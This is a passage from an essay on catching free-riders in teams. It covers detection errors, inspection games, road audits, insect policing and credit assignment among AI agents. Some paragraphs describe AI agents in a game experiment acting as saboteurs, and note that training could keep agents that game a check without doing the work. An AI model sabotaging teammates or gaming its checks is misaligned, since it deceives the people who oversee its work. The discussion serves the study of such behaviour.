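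If teams whose members could penalise one another performed better, a good log and permission to act on it would be enough. If only the teams with an officer performed better, a group should not start tracking without a budget for enforcement. If the teams in which nobody could act did just as well, visibility alone would be enough, as the visibility view predicts. The test would have to last for months, because grudges over punishment may take longer to appear than the extra effort. It should also include both small teams that talk every day and large ones whose members rarely meet. On present evidence, members are more likely to enforce the rules well in the small teams, and the large ones will probably need an officer.

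## How accurate does detection have to be?

An officer who fines free-riders based on a log will sometimes miss one and sometimes fine a contributor. One author of the shared report may skip her check and get away with it because her section contained no errors. Another may check hers for 5 hours, overlook one mistake and look careless. Both kinds of error weaken the reason to contribute, because missing free-riders makes free-riding safer and fining contributors makes contributing riskier.

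### When contributing pays

Let the detection rate d be the chance that the officer flags a free-rider, and the false-alarm rate a the chance that she flags a contributor. Everyone she flags pays a penalty F. A free-rider gains g and expects to lose dF. A contributor forgoes g and still expects to lose aF. Contributing therefore pays at least as well as free-riding only if

(d − a)F ≥ g

In the public goods game with Fehr and Gächter's payoffs, g is 12 tokens. If the officer flags 80 percent of free-riders and 5 percent of contributors, a penalty of 16 tokens is enough. If she flags 30 percent of free-riders and 20 percent of contributors, the penalty has to be 120, six times what a player starts the round with. If the two rates are equal, no penalty will work, because contributing doesn't lower a player's chance of being flagged.

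Contributors also pay for the officer's mistakes. When all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens before fines. With the better rates, fines cost each player an average of 0.8 tokens a round. With the worse rates, they cost 24, leaving each player with 8 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed and there were no fines. In general, a contributor loses g × a/(d − a). Full cooperation raises each player's earnings by 12 tokens in this game, so unless the group returns the fines to its members, they are better off only if the detection rate is more than twice the false-alarm rate.

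*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) traces the condition to a 1986 model of court errors by the economist Ivan Png. The condition implies that one more percentage point of false alarms weakens deterrence as much as one point less of detection. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this with a game in which a student could take 10 euros from another and was fined 10 if the computer caught him. When it caught every thief and fined nobody else, stealing brought no profit, and 29 percent stole. When it missed half the thieves, 81 percent stole. When it caught every thief but also fined half the honest students, 87 percent stole.

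In a second study with 144 new students, 75 percent stole when the computer missed thieves and 92 percent when it fined honest students, so false alarms seemed to do more damage. This was probably because the students disliked risk. They began with 10 euros. Under false alarms, a thief was sure to end with 10 euros, while an honest student ended with either 10 or nothing. When the computer missed some thieves, an honest student was sure to end with 10 euros, while a thief ended with either 10 or 20. Rizzolli and Stanca then changed the starting sums so that thieves who might be missed ended with 0 or 10 euros and honest students facing false alarms ended with 10 or 20. The gap reversed, with 94 percent stealing when the computer missed thieves and 78 percent when it fined honest students. The students apparently cared about the sums at stake and not about the injustice of a wrongful fine.

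Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, found that fining contributors by mistake and failing to fine free-riders were equally harmful in a public goods game with 390 students. An automatic fine of 80 percent of whatever a player kept raised contributions from 24 to 86 percent of what players had. Contributions fell when the researchers introduced errors, and fell further when errors were more frequent. A fine of 60 percent still roughly doubled contributions, although it was too small to make free-riding unprofitable even without errors.

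The condition also implies that a group can make up for poor detection with harsher penalties, since halving d − a and doubling F leaves the incentive unchanged. The experimental evidence is mixed on whether people respond that way. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, found that potential violators reacted strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size, and Sousa (2010) found that sanctions failed to raise cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. But Markussen and colleagues cite a speeding experiment by DeAngelo and Charness in which a severe but unlikely fine deterred people more than a mild but likely one with the same average cost. A group with a weak detector therefore can't count on a 120-token penalty to deter free-riding as well as a 16-token penalty would with a good detector.

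### How many of the accused are guilty?

A detector accurate enough to deter free-riding can still flag more contributors than free-riders. Suppose a group of 100 contains 5 free-riders, and the officer has the better rates, flagging each free-rider with probability 0.8 and each contributor with probability 0.05. On average she flags 4 free-riders and 4.75 of the 95 contributors, so fewer than half of the people she flags are free-riders.

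| Free-riders among 100 members | Flagged free-riders | Flagged contributors | Share of the accused who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 14% |

With the worse rates of 0.3 and 0.2, only 7 percent of those she accuses would be guilty in a group with 5 free-riders.

The more free-riding the officer's fines deter, the larger the share of her accusations that are false. If a fine of 16 tokens deters all 100 members, she still flags about 5 of them every round, all of whom contributed. She may be tempted to let them off, but if members expect that, the fine no longer deters anyone. The business partners in Radner, Myerson and Maskin's model faced the same difficulty because they had to punish each other for failures that were nobody's fault.

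A second check can help a great deal if the officer fines only members whom two independent checks both flag. The detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.0025. The necessary penalty rises only from 16 to 19 tokens, and in the group with 5 free-riders, the share of fined members who are guilty rises from 46 to 93 percent. The officer needs to repeat the check for only about 9 members in 100. With the worse rates, however, the same rule would double the necessary penalty to 240 tokens, and 89 percent of the people she fined would still be innocent.

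The checks also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If an author's careful checking leaves no trace in the file, a second person who reads the same file will reach the same wrong conclusion as the first. Asking the author what she did would be a better second check, because its errors would have different causes.

Lawyers have long considered punishing the innocent worse than missing the guilty. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. The deterrence condition doesn't support such a ratio, but it leaves out some of the harm from false alarms. A wrongful fine takes money from someone, while no one is fined when a free-rider is missed. Markussen and colleagues let their students bid to replace one kind of error with the other. The students paid more to avoid wrongful fines, and the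 difference was about what those fines would have cost them. False alarms may also lead contributors to leave if they can, as Rizzolli and Stanca note, citing earlier work on how errors discourage people from joining worthwhile activities.

### When checking is costly

So far the officer has checked everybody. If she instead checks a random half of the members, both of her rates halve, to 0.4 and 0.025, and the penalty has to double from 16 to 32 tokens. She may also choose how often to check, and how much reason she has to check depends on how many free-riders she expects to find.

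Economists study this problem with the inspection game. Suppose the inspector's checks never err, each check costs her 3 tokens, and she earns 10 tokens for every free-rider she catches. The penalty for a caught free-rider is 16 tokens. The member's payoffs below are measured relative to contributing unchecked.

| | Officer checks | Officer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Member free-rides | Member −4, officer +7 | Member +12, officer 0 |
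| Member contributes | Member 0, officer −3 | Member 0, officer 0 |

If the officer always checked, the member would contribute. Each check would then waste 3 tokens, so the officer would stop checking, the member would start to free-ride, and the officer would have a reason to check again. Because no fixed choice lasts, both have to be unpredictable. The member is willing to vary her behaviour only if free-riding and contributing earn her the same amount. This requires the chance of a check times 16 to equal 12, so the officer checks 75 percent of the time. The officer is willing to vary only if the chance of free-riding times 10 equals the 3-token cost of a check, so the member free-rides 30 percent of the time.

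Now suppose the group triples the penalty to 48 tokens. The officer then has to check only 25 percent of the time to keep the member indifferent. The member still free-rides 30 percent of the time, because that rate depends on the officer's costs and rewards, which have not changed. In general, the rate of offending is the cost of a check divided by the reward for a catch, and the rate of checking is the offender's gain divided by the penalty (Rauhut and Junker, 2009, *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*).

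On this account, a group that wants less free-riding has to change the officer's incentives. If a check cost her 1 token instead of 3, members would free-ride 10 percent of the time. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, describes the general pattern that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behavior. Free-riding never disappears completely, because an officer who expected to find no free-riders would not check.

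Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction about penalties with 196 people in Leipzig. In each of 30 rounds, two participants could each steal from the other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each participant was assigned an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check whether they had stolen and earned 10 for catching a thief. The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest, and the order varied between sessions. If everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes, the higher fine would have left stealing at 50 percent and reduced inspection from 83 to 20 percent.

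Stealing and inspection both fell when the fine rose. Inspectors cut back less than the theory predicted, so thieves had reason to steal less. The fine also appeared to affect stealing more than inspection. Rauhut and Junker concluded that penalties deter because people are imperfect strategists. That is encouraging for a group with a human officer, but an officer with years of experience, or a computer program that adjusts its checks based on what they find, might behave more as the theory predicts.

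The problem comes from letting the officer decide each time whether to look. If the group commits in advance to checking 76 percent of contributions at random, a fine of 16 tokens makes free-riding unprofitable every time. With a fine of 48 tokens, checking 26 percent is enough, so the higher fine reduces the work of checking without bringing free-riding back. The group then has to keep making checks that find nothing, which is hard to justify to anyone who judges the officer by how many people she catches.

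### Punishing on doubtful evidence

When members punish each other, nobody sets the penalty at the level the condition requires. Peer punishment raises contributions in many groups when members know who contributed what. It works much less well when they are unsure, and one might expect them to respond by punishing less.

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni tested this in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* with 192 students in Bonn. They used Fehr and Gächter's payoffs and kept the same groups of four together for ten rounds. Each player saw a figure for each other member's contribution. Depending on the version, this figure was correct 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time and was otherwise a random number. Every player received 10 extra tokens a round, and in the versions with punishment, each token a player spent on punishing someone took 3 tokens from that person. The last two columns below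 give the group's earnings as a share of what full cooperation would have added. The figures for accurate information without punishment come from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

| Information | Punishment | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of possible gain, rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% accurate | Yes | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% accurate | Yes | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
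| 50% accurate | Yes | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 100% accurate | No | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |
| 50% accurate | No | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |

Errors made little difference to groups that could not punish. In groups that could, an error rate of 10 percent hardly reduced contributions, but it kept earnings from rising in later rounds as they did with accurate information. With an error rate of 50 percent, players who could punish earned 31.2 tokens a round, compared with 35.3 for players who had equally poor information but could not punish. Those who could punish could have earned at least as much as the others by not doing so.

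Players punished in 13 percent of their opportunities when the information about contributions was accurate and in 25 percent when half of it was wrong, although each punishment was slightly milder. When half of the information was wrong, players who appeared to have given far less than the punisher were punished less, and those who appeared to have given about the same were punished much more, so punishment depended less on what people had done. After receiving one point of punishment, below-average contributors gave about 0.7 tokens more in the next round, while those who had given at least the average gave about 0.5 less. These reactions were much the same whatever the quality of the information, and players who were wrongly punished did not excuse it on the grounds that the punisher might have been misinformed.

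Even half-random information could have deterred people from giving nothing. Each teammate had a 72.5 percent chance of seeing a figure below 10 tokens for a player who gave nothing, compared with 25 percent for a player who gave all 20. If every teammate who saw a figure that low had taken away 8.5 tokens, giving everything would have paid better than giving nothing, but the players who did punish took away an average of only 5.5. Taking away 8.5 tokens each time would also have used up about 8.5 of the 12 tokens that each player gains from full cooperation, through wrongful punishments and the cost of imposing them.

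Outsiders may punish more carefully. The punishers in Baumann and Friehe's experiment had not been victims, and the quality of the evidence did affect whether they punished. That is a reason to leave doubtful cases to someone with no stake in the outcome, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

Ten rounds may be too few for the benefits of punishment to exceed its cost. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had 339 students in Sydney play 50 rounds in groups of three. Each student contributed all or none of her 20 tokens, and each contributed token paid 0.5 tokens to every member. In half of the versions, the public record wrongly listed a contributor as having given nothing 10 percent of the time. It never listed a free-rider as having contributed, so the detection rate was 1 and the false-alarm rate 0.1. Since free-riding gained a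 player 10 tokens, a penalty of just over 11 was enough to deter it. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the punished player in the regular version and 6 in the strong one.

| | Average contribution, accurate record | With 10% false alarms | Average earnings, accurate record | With 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular punishment | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
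| Strong punishment | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With an accurate record, stronger punishment brought higher earnings. With false alarms, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, yet players earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. They also earned less than groups without punishment. That difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison of groups, but it was in a regression that used all the rounds. Earnings levelled off in the second half of the game, so more time would probably not have helped.

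Strong punishment did better because it punished free-riders more heavily without punishing players recorded as contributors significantly more. Players still earned about what they would have without any punishment, because false alarms kept occurring. When all three members contribute, the record wrongly shows at least one of them as not contributing in 27 percent of rounds. In the groups with strong punishment, where about 80 percent of decisions were to contribute, roughly 29 percent of the entries showing no contribution must have been false. Contributors who were punished became less likely to contribute in the next round. This effect was weaker, but still present, when the record had been wrong about them, perhaps because they understood why they had been punished.

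Groups can reduce this damage by changing who decides on punishment and what information they have. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) reports a later experiment in which members voted on whether to punish someone. Cooperation and earnings were higher than when individuals punished alone, with or without errors in the record, mainly because a majority seldom supported punishing contributors. Voting can also reduce errors if each voter checks independently, but not if they all read the same faulty log. With the better rates, a majority of three independent checks would flag 90 percent of free-riders and less than 1 percent of contributors.

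Another remedy is to let members pay for better information. Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, gave players this option and found that most who bought the information then punished free-riders, which substantially raised the group's efficiency. But someone has to pay for the checking, so it can suffer from second-order free-riding.

### Telling AI agents to find the culprit

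In these experiments, a computer supplied the errors at a known rate. But in the video-game kitchen of Heo and colleagues, the AI agents had to form their own suspicions while they worked. They ran 720 three-minute episodes across three kitchen layouts. Some teams had no saboteur, and the others had one of three kinds: an agent that broke promises, one that left items on out-of-the-way tables, or one that took over its teammates' jobs.

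Agents in every team were told to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant teammate about them. In some teams, they were given a stronger instruction, which was to also identify who was causing the trouble and address that agent directly. The rates of naming and diagnosis below are for teams with the weaker instruction.

| Saboteur's behaviour | Teammates named it | One message named it and described the problem | Soups, weaker instruction | Soups, stronger instruction |
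|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke its promises | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Took over others' jobs | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Left items on distant tables | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| No saboteur | – | – | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The naming rates are hard to interpret without matching false-alarm rates, because a team whose members blamed one another for everything would also name every saboteur. The share of episodes in which a single message both named the saboteur and described the problem is more informative, because the agent must have noticed something specific. When items went missing on distant tables, agents saw the empty chopping board long after the saboteur had emptied it. In 64 of 90 such episodes, they repeated the same request to the saboteur without adding anything new.

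Agents may also have blamed the wrong teammate because the cause of a disruption was far from its effect. In a small pilot, Heo and colleagues moved this saboteur from delivering ingredients to a later stage, such as serving. Its teammates then took 118 to 138 steps to name it, compared with 72 to 77 when it delivered ingredients. Heo and colleagues think the agents at first blamed teammates earlier in the line. A log that recorded only where the work stopped could lead to the same mistake.

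The stronger instruction seemed to help in the hardest case, where output rose from 2.7 to 4.8 soups. It also cut the output of teams without a saboteur from 8.0 to 5.0. Judging by the chat logs, agents mistook ordinary delays for someone's failure. Each accusation then interrupted two agents, one to make it and one to answer it, over problems that would have resolved themselves. No one imposed any penalties, so the whole drop in output came from lost time and attention.

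On these figures, the stronger instruction would raise expected output only if a team were at least 59 percent likely to contain a saboteur of the hardest kind. Even that threshold may be too low. In the full set of 90 episodes for each condition, teams with the weaker instruction averaged 4.7 soups with this saboteur and 7.4 with none. Compared with those averages, the stronger instruction barely raised the output of sabotaged teams and still lowered the output of normal teams by 2.4 soups. A team with no particular reason to suspect anyone would do better to report stalled work and wait to blame anyone until the evidence points to a member.

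## How do free-riders adapt to what is measured?

A detection rate of 80 percent lasts only if free-riders keep holding back in the same way. Once members know what an officer records, they can hold back on work she doesn't record. Tracking may therefore favour forms of free-riding that it doesn't detect. The group still benefits if most free-riders start to contribute, or if the others switch to something that does little harm. But it can also end up with free-riding that is harder to find and more damaging than before.

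### Two tasks, one of them measured

Members can shift their effort this way without deceiving anyone. Suppose an author has ten hours for her chapter and divides them between writing, which the log counts, and checking facts, which leaves no trace. The chapter is worthless without both, so let its value be the hours of writing multiplied by the hours of checking. Left to herself, she splits her time equally, and the chapter is worth 5 × 5 = 25.

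Now the group gives her r points for each hour of writing. She dislikes a lopsided week, and moving x hours from checking to writing causes her x²/2 points of discomfort. She moves hours until moving any more would add more discomfort than reward, which happens when x = r.

| Reward per hour of writing | Hours of writing | Hours of checking | Value of the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
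| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who looked only at the log would think she improved each time the reward rose. A reward can still help if the measured task is the one she neglects. If she enjoyed checking so much that she would spend only 2 hours writing without a reward, a reward of 3 would raise the chapter's value from 16 to 25, but a reward of 6 would bring it back down to 16.

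In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analysed a more extreme version in which a member minds only how many hours she works in total. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then leads her to spend all her time on it. On a fixed wage, she doesn't care how she divides her hours, so she is willing to divide them as the group asks. Holmström and Milgrom proved that the fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential, even for someone who doesn't mind risky pay.

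The proof assumes that people will do some work without being rewarded for it. Someone who works only when paid for results would produce nothing on a fixed wage. The case for weak incentives therefore depends on members being the kind of people that advocates of commitment have in mind. If the group has a rough measure of checking, it can reward both tasks at the same rate. But Holmström explains that it must then keep both rewards low, because a large reward based on a rough measure would make a member's pay depend too much on luck.

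Holmström and Milgrom used their result to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often penalise delay but contracts to remodel a home seldom do, even though remodelling delays are common and disruptive. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so their builders have less scope to save time by doing worse work. Holmström and Milgrom also mention the simpler explanation that homeowners keep changing their plans.

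Tracking can create free-riding where there was none. If members split their time between their own projects and joint work where nobody can tell who did what, rewarding the individual projects draws effort away from the joint work. Holmström and Milgrom thought this made piece rates especially risky in large organisations.

One remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one person's job and the rest in another's. The group can then reward the first person strongly without distracting the second. In the same model, only one person should be responsible for each task, which supports naming an owner even when people wouldn't wait for others to act.

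Another remedy is to give a member a stake in whatever the group cannot measure. Fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90 percent of their sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus. A franchisee has more reason than a manager not to neglect the restaurant to increase this month's sales, because she would be damaging her own property rather than the company's.

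### Audits of village roads

Theory alone isn't enough to tell how much of the gain from tracking is lost to such shifts. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) measured this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build gravel roads with public money. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers. Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was 4 percent. Afterwards his engineers dug samples out of the roads, surveyed local prices and wages, and compared what each road should have cost with what the village reported spending.

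Without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2 percent with one. Olken estimated the reduction in several ways and put it at about 8 percentage points. It was similar whether the auditors came during construction or only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused it.

Even before Olken arrived, the thieves had apparently adapted to what others could check. The prices in the villages' accounts, which anyone could check, were accurate. All the missing money came from overstated quantities of materials such as sand, which take an engineer to measure once they are under a road.

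The auditors examined the accounts and the road but did not ask who had been hired. In audited villages, relatives of local officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since about 30 percent of all households surveyed had such work.

Officials may have hired relatives to replace theft with favours, or because they trusted them to work well. Olken leaned towards the first explanation. Villagers with many social ties, who might also be expected to work reliably, did not gain jobs in the same way, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled work. He called this evidence suggestive but not definitive.

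Olken estimated that the audits were still worthwhile. Each cost about $500, including the burden of the extra taxes and the villagers' time at meetings. He also counted the $468 that officials lost in stolen money as a cost, because officials are members of society too. Better roads, higher wages and other changes in spending were worth $1,213, which left a net benefit of about $245 per village.

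This sum excludes any harm from favouritism. To cancel the benefit, favouritism would have to cost a village another $245, or about 3 percent of a typical project's budget. That seems unlikely if the relatives did the work they were paid for, and Olken found no change in cheap aspects of road quality such as how firmly the surface was packed. But his estimate can't account for how a family feels when it loses a job to the village head's cousin.

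Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their own pay, while the whole village would share the benefit of catching someone who stole gravel. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis of the same experiment, found that villagers' monitoring substantially reduced missing spending without an audit but had no effect with one. Official tracking can therefore displace informal monitoring as well as theft.

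The experiment covered a single round of road building. Olken warned that if audits became routine, officials might build relationships with the auditors and learn to bribe them, so rotating auditors might be better. His results show how people respond to a new check, and they may respond differently to one they have had years to study.

### Policing in bees and wasps

Insect colonies have policed their members for millions of years. A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Natural selection favours this because she is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. This harms the colony, because egg-laying workers do less work and lay more eggs than it can raise.

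Other workers find and destroy most of these eggs. They don't need to know which worker laid an egg, only that the queen didn't. They also don't need to punish the layer, because destroying the egg removes what she would have gained. Workers benefit from doing this because a honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so a worker is on average more closely related to the queen's sons than to the sons of other workers.

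Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. They measured policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's, and free-riding by the share of workers with active ovaries. Five of the ten species appear below.

| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries | The same in colonies without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|
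| Honeybee | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| European hornet | 98% | 3% | 12% |
| Red wasp | 72% | 9% | 20% |
| Asian paper wasp | 41% | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, the more effective the policing, the fewer workers laid eggs (correlation −0.94). The last column helps rule out other explanations, because policing stops when a colony loses its queen. Honeybee workers then start laying in large numbers, while the share of workers that lay hardly changes in paper wasps, whose policing had missed most eggs.

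If kinship alone kept workers from laying eggs, fewer should lay in species whose workers are more closely related. Wenseleers and Ratnieks found this pattern only in colonies without a queen. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in the species with closer relatedness, which fits the idea that policing, not kinship, restrained them. This was an observational comparison of only ten species. Still, fewer than one honeybee worker in a thousand lays eggs, which suggests that policing can suppress a form of free-riding for a very long time without most of it continuing in secret.

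### What hiding costs

Some insects evade policing. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers) describes stingless bees that control which larvae become queens by raising most of them in cells too small for a full-sized queen. In one species, only 0.6 percent of the larvae in these cells develop into dwarf queens instead of workers. Dwarfs make up 86 percent of the queens reared but only 22 percent of those that head colonies, so a dwarf's chance of heading a colony is roughly a twentieth of a normal queen's. In a related group of bees, queens and workers grow in identical cells, so larvae can become queens without being dwarfs, and up to 20 percent do.

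Other workers escape policing, in which nestmates or the queen destroy their eggs. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own queen, who would otherwise eat their eggs.

Cape honeybees, from the far south of Africa, have a much more damaging method. Their workers can produce daughters without mating, so a successful worker leaves near-copies of herself. In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of another African subspecies. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002) reports that parasitic Cape workers laid eggs in the northern colonies even when the queen was present, and that the eggs escaped destruction. The parasites all descended from a single worker. The eggs may survive because they smell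 like a queen's.

Host workers raise the daughters of parasitic Cape honeybee workers and feed them better than their own sisters. *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)* (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002) reports that the colony then brings in less food, fighting breaks out, the queen disappears and the colony dies, on average after about nine weeks. The daughters move on to other colonies. The paper cites an estimate that Cape workers had taken control of 30,000 colonies.

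The Cape workers could already produce daughters when they arrived in the northern colonies, so policing there did not create this free-rider from nothing. However, *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* notes that in their home region they rarely reproduce in colonies with a queen. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found that colonies of both subspecies removed eggs laid by workers of either subspecies. Policing in the north may therefore have removed the eggs of most newcomers, leaving more room for the one lineage it missed.

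Neumann and Hepburn report that this lineage seems to kill colonies faster than Cape workers from the home region do, perhaps because competition between parasitic strains favoured the most aggressive. It is also worse at reaching new colonies unaided. A parasite that kills its host quickly can persist only if it keeps finding new hosts, and beekeepers helped this lineage find them by moving hives around the country.

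### Tumours

The cells of a body also form a collective, although they don't choose their behaviour. A healthy cell divides only when signals from the rest of the body allow it, and normally destroys itself if it is badly damaged. A cancer cell is not held back by these limits and multiplies using nutrients that other cells help to supply. Its descendants vary, and the immune system kills many of those it recognises as abnormal. The survivors tend to be the ones it recognises least, so although the immune system keeps many tumours from growing, it can also select for cells that escape it.

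Biologists have also compared parasitic insects to cancer. *Cancer*, an article on the ecology of the disease, calls the parasitic Cape bees a lethal and highly contagious "social cancer". It also mentions a Japanese ant species in which all females normally work and lay eggs, except for one lineage that lays more eggs and does little work.

An important difference is that the Cape lineage is contagious, while nearly all tumours are not. A tumour almost always dies with its host, so each new one has to find its own way past the body's defences, which have been improving over countless generations. The Cape lineage carries its method from one colony to the next. Hidden free-riding in a human team is likewise more dangerous if members can teach it to one another or carry it to their next job.

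### When displacement leaves the group better off

Let H be the harm an open free-rider does to the group and H′ the harm done by one who hides. Suppose tracking leads a share s of free-riders to hide and the rest to contribute. Before counting the cost of the tracking itself, the group is better off if

sH′ < H

An author who skips her check creates 12 hours of later corrections for the team. If she pretends to have done it, that might rise to 20 hours, because her colleagues rely on her section and build on its errors. Tracking would then reduce the total harm as long as fewer than 60 percent of those who used to skip the check now pretend and the rest do it. If ten authors had been skipping it and five pretended, the harm would fall from 120 hours to 100. If seven pretended, it would rise to 140.

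The share of members who hide their free-riding depends largely on how much work it takes to hide. Skipping the check saves an author five hours. If faking it convincingly takes four hours, she gains little and will probably do what the group wants, as most stingless bee larvae do. If faking it takes five minutes, the share who fake it may start high and grow as others copy them.

Free-riders usually begin with the form of free-riding that benefits them most, so the one they switch to once that form is measured normally benefits them less. This discourages switching but doesn't limit the harm to everyone else. Holmström describes how the American bank Wells Fargo set its branch managers demanding sales targets and measured their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts in customers' names without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank only about $2.6 million, but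 it paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees lost their jobs, and the damage to its reputation was even greater.

A group can also make hiding less attractive by changing its checks. Suppose an author needs 20 hours to work out how to fake a check, and each fake then saves her 5 hours. She saves time overall only if the method works for more than four reports, so an editor who changes the checks after every three would remove the incentive. But if ten authors split the work and share the method, each spends only 2 hours and comes out ahead after one report. A group therefore has to change its checks more often when its members freely share ways around them.

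Bees can strengthen their defences too. Neumann and Pirk (2019), in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, placed young workers from the parasitic lineage in four northern colonies, removed any survivors after ten days, and introduced a new batch 36 hours later. The parasites' average daily death rate rose from 19.7 percent in the first round to 39.4 percent in the second. Most were gone before the six and a half days or so they need to develop active ovaries.

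The death rate of harmless strangers from the hosts' own subspecies also rose, from 13.8 to 21.3 percent, though this could have been chance. A group that becomes more alert after an attack may also raise more false alarms. The experiment was small. The parasites continued to kill thousands of colonies a year, so faster rejection has evidently not stopped them.

### Members who reason or are designed

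People can adapt much faster than bees because they can work out the effects of a rule in advance. The Indonesian officials changed their behaviour after an announcement, without waiting to see whom the auditors caught. People can also see that a trick would harm something they care about and decide against it. A worker bee whose eggs escape detection has no comparable reason to stop, so the biological cases probably exaggerate how many members of a committed team would exploit a gap in its tracking.

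The people who design checks can also reason. Unlike natural selection, they can work out what a false record would look like and search for it before they have met that form of cheating. When American schools came under pressure to raise test scores, cheating spread through Atlanta's public schools. Holmström reports that 44 of the 56 schools investigated had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. The tampering produced extraordinary gains and losses in a single year, which gave investigators a reason to look closer.

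Olken could see what the audits missed because he also collected information that had no consequences for the officials. He didn't share his engineers' measurements with the auditors, and he surveyed households about who had worked on the roads. A team could do something similar by occasionally having an outsider recheck a few chapters, with no effect on anyone's pay. If the log kept improving while the rechecked chapters did not, the team would know that its members were adapting to the log.

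AI agents differ from both bees and people because developers can change what the agents try to do as well as what they are rewarded for. But training can also work like selection. If a developer keeps whichever version of an agent scores best on a check, a version that gets the score without doing the work may survive alongside one that does it. The flaw could then appear in every copy at once. Identical copies may also be easier to police, since what a developer learns from one applies to the others. Neumann and Pirk suggested that host bees might learn to recognise the parasitic lineage more easily for the same reason.

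Heo and colleagues fixed how each saboteur in their video-game kitchen behaved, so their experiment cannot show whether an agent would switch to a less obvious kind of sabotage if its teammates got better at spotting the more obvious kinds. To find out, a developer would have to let agents adapt to a log over many rounds and also measure their work in a second way, not used in their training. The second measure would stay informative only as long as nobody used it to decide which agents to keep.

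## Can contributions be traced in a team of AI agents?

Developers can log every message, tool call and file change that a team of AI agents makes, which is far more than an editor could record about six human authors. But even a complete log does not show how much each agent contributed to the result. If one agent drafts a plan, another rewrites it and a third carries it out, the log does not show what the team would have achieved without any one of them. Working out each agent's contribution, which is called credit assignment, requires a comparison with runs that never took place.

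### Two rules for dividing credit

Under the simplest rule, the developer removes an agent, runs the job again and credits the agent with the difference. Suppose two agents look for a fault in a program, and finding it is worth 60 to the team. Either agent would find it alone, so the team still earns 60 if the developer removes one of them. Each agent's credit is therefore 0, even though the team would earn nothing if the developer removed both.

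The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages how much an agent adds to the team's result over all the orders in which the agents could have joined the team.

Credit of agent i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of agents that joined before agent i, and v is what a set of agents earns. If the first agent joins first, it adds 60 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins first, it adds 60 and the first adds nothing. Each agent's average is 30, and the credits add up to the 60 the team earned.

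| | First alone | Second alone | Both | Credit by removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent can do the job | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 and 0 | 30 and 30 |
| The job needs both | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 and 60 | 30 and 30 |
| The second sends only blank messages | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 and 0 | 60 and 0 |

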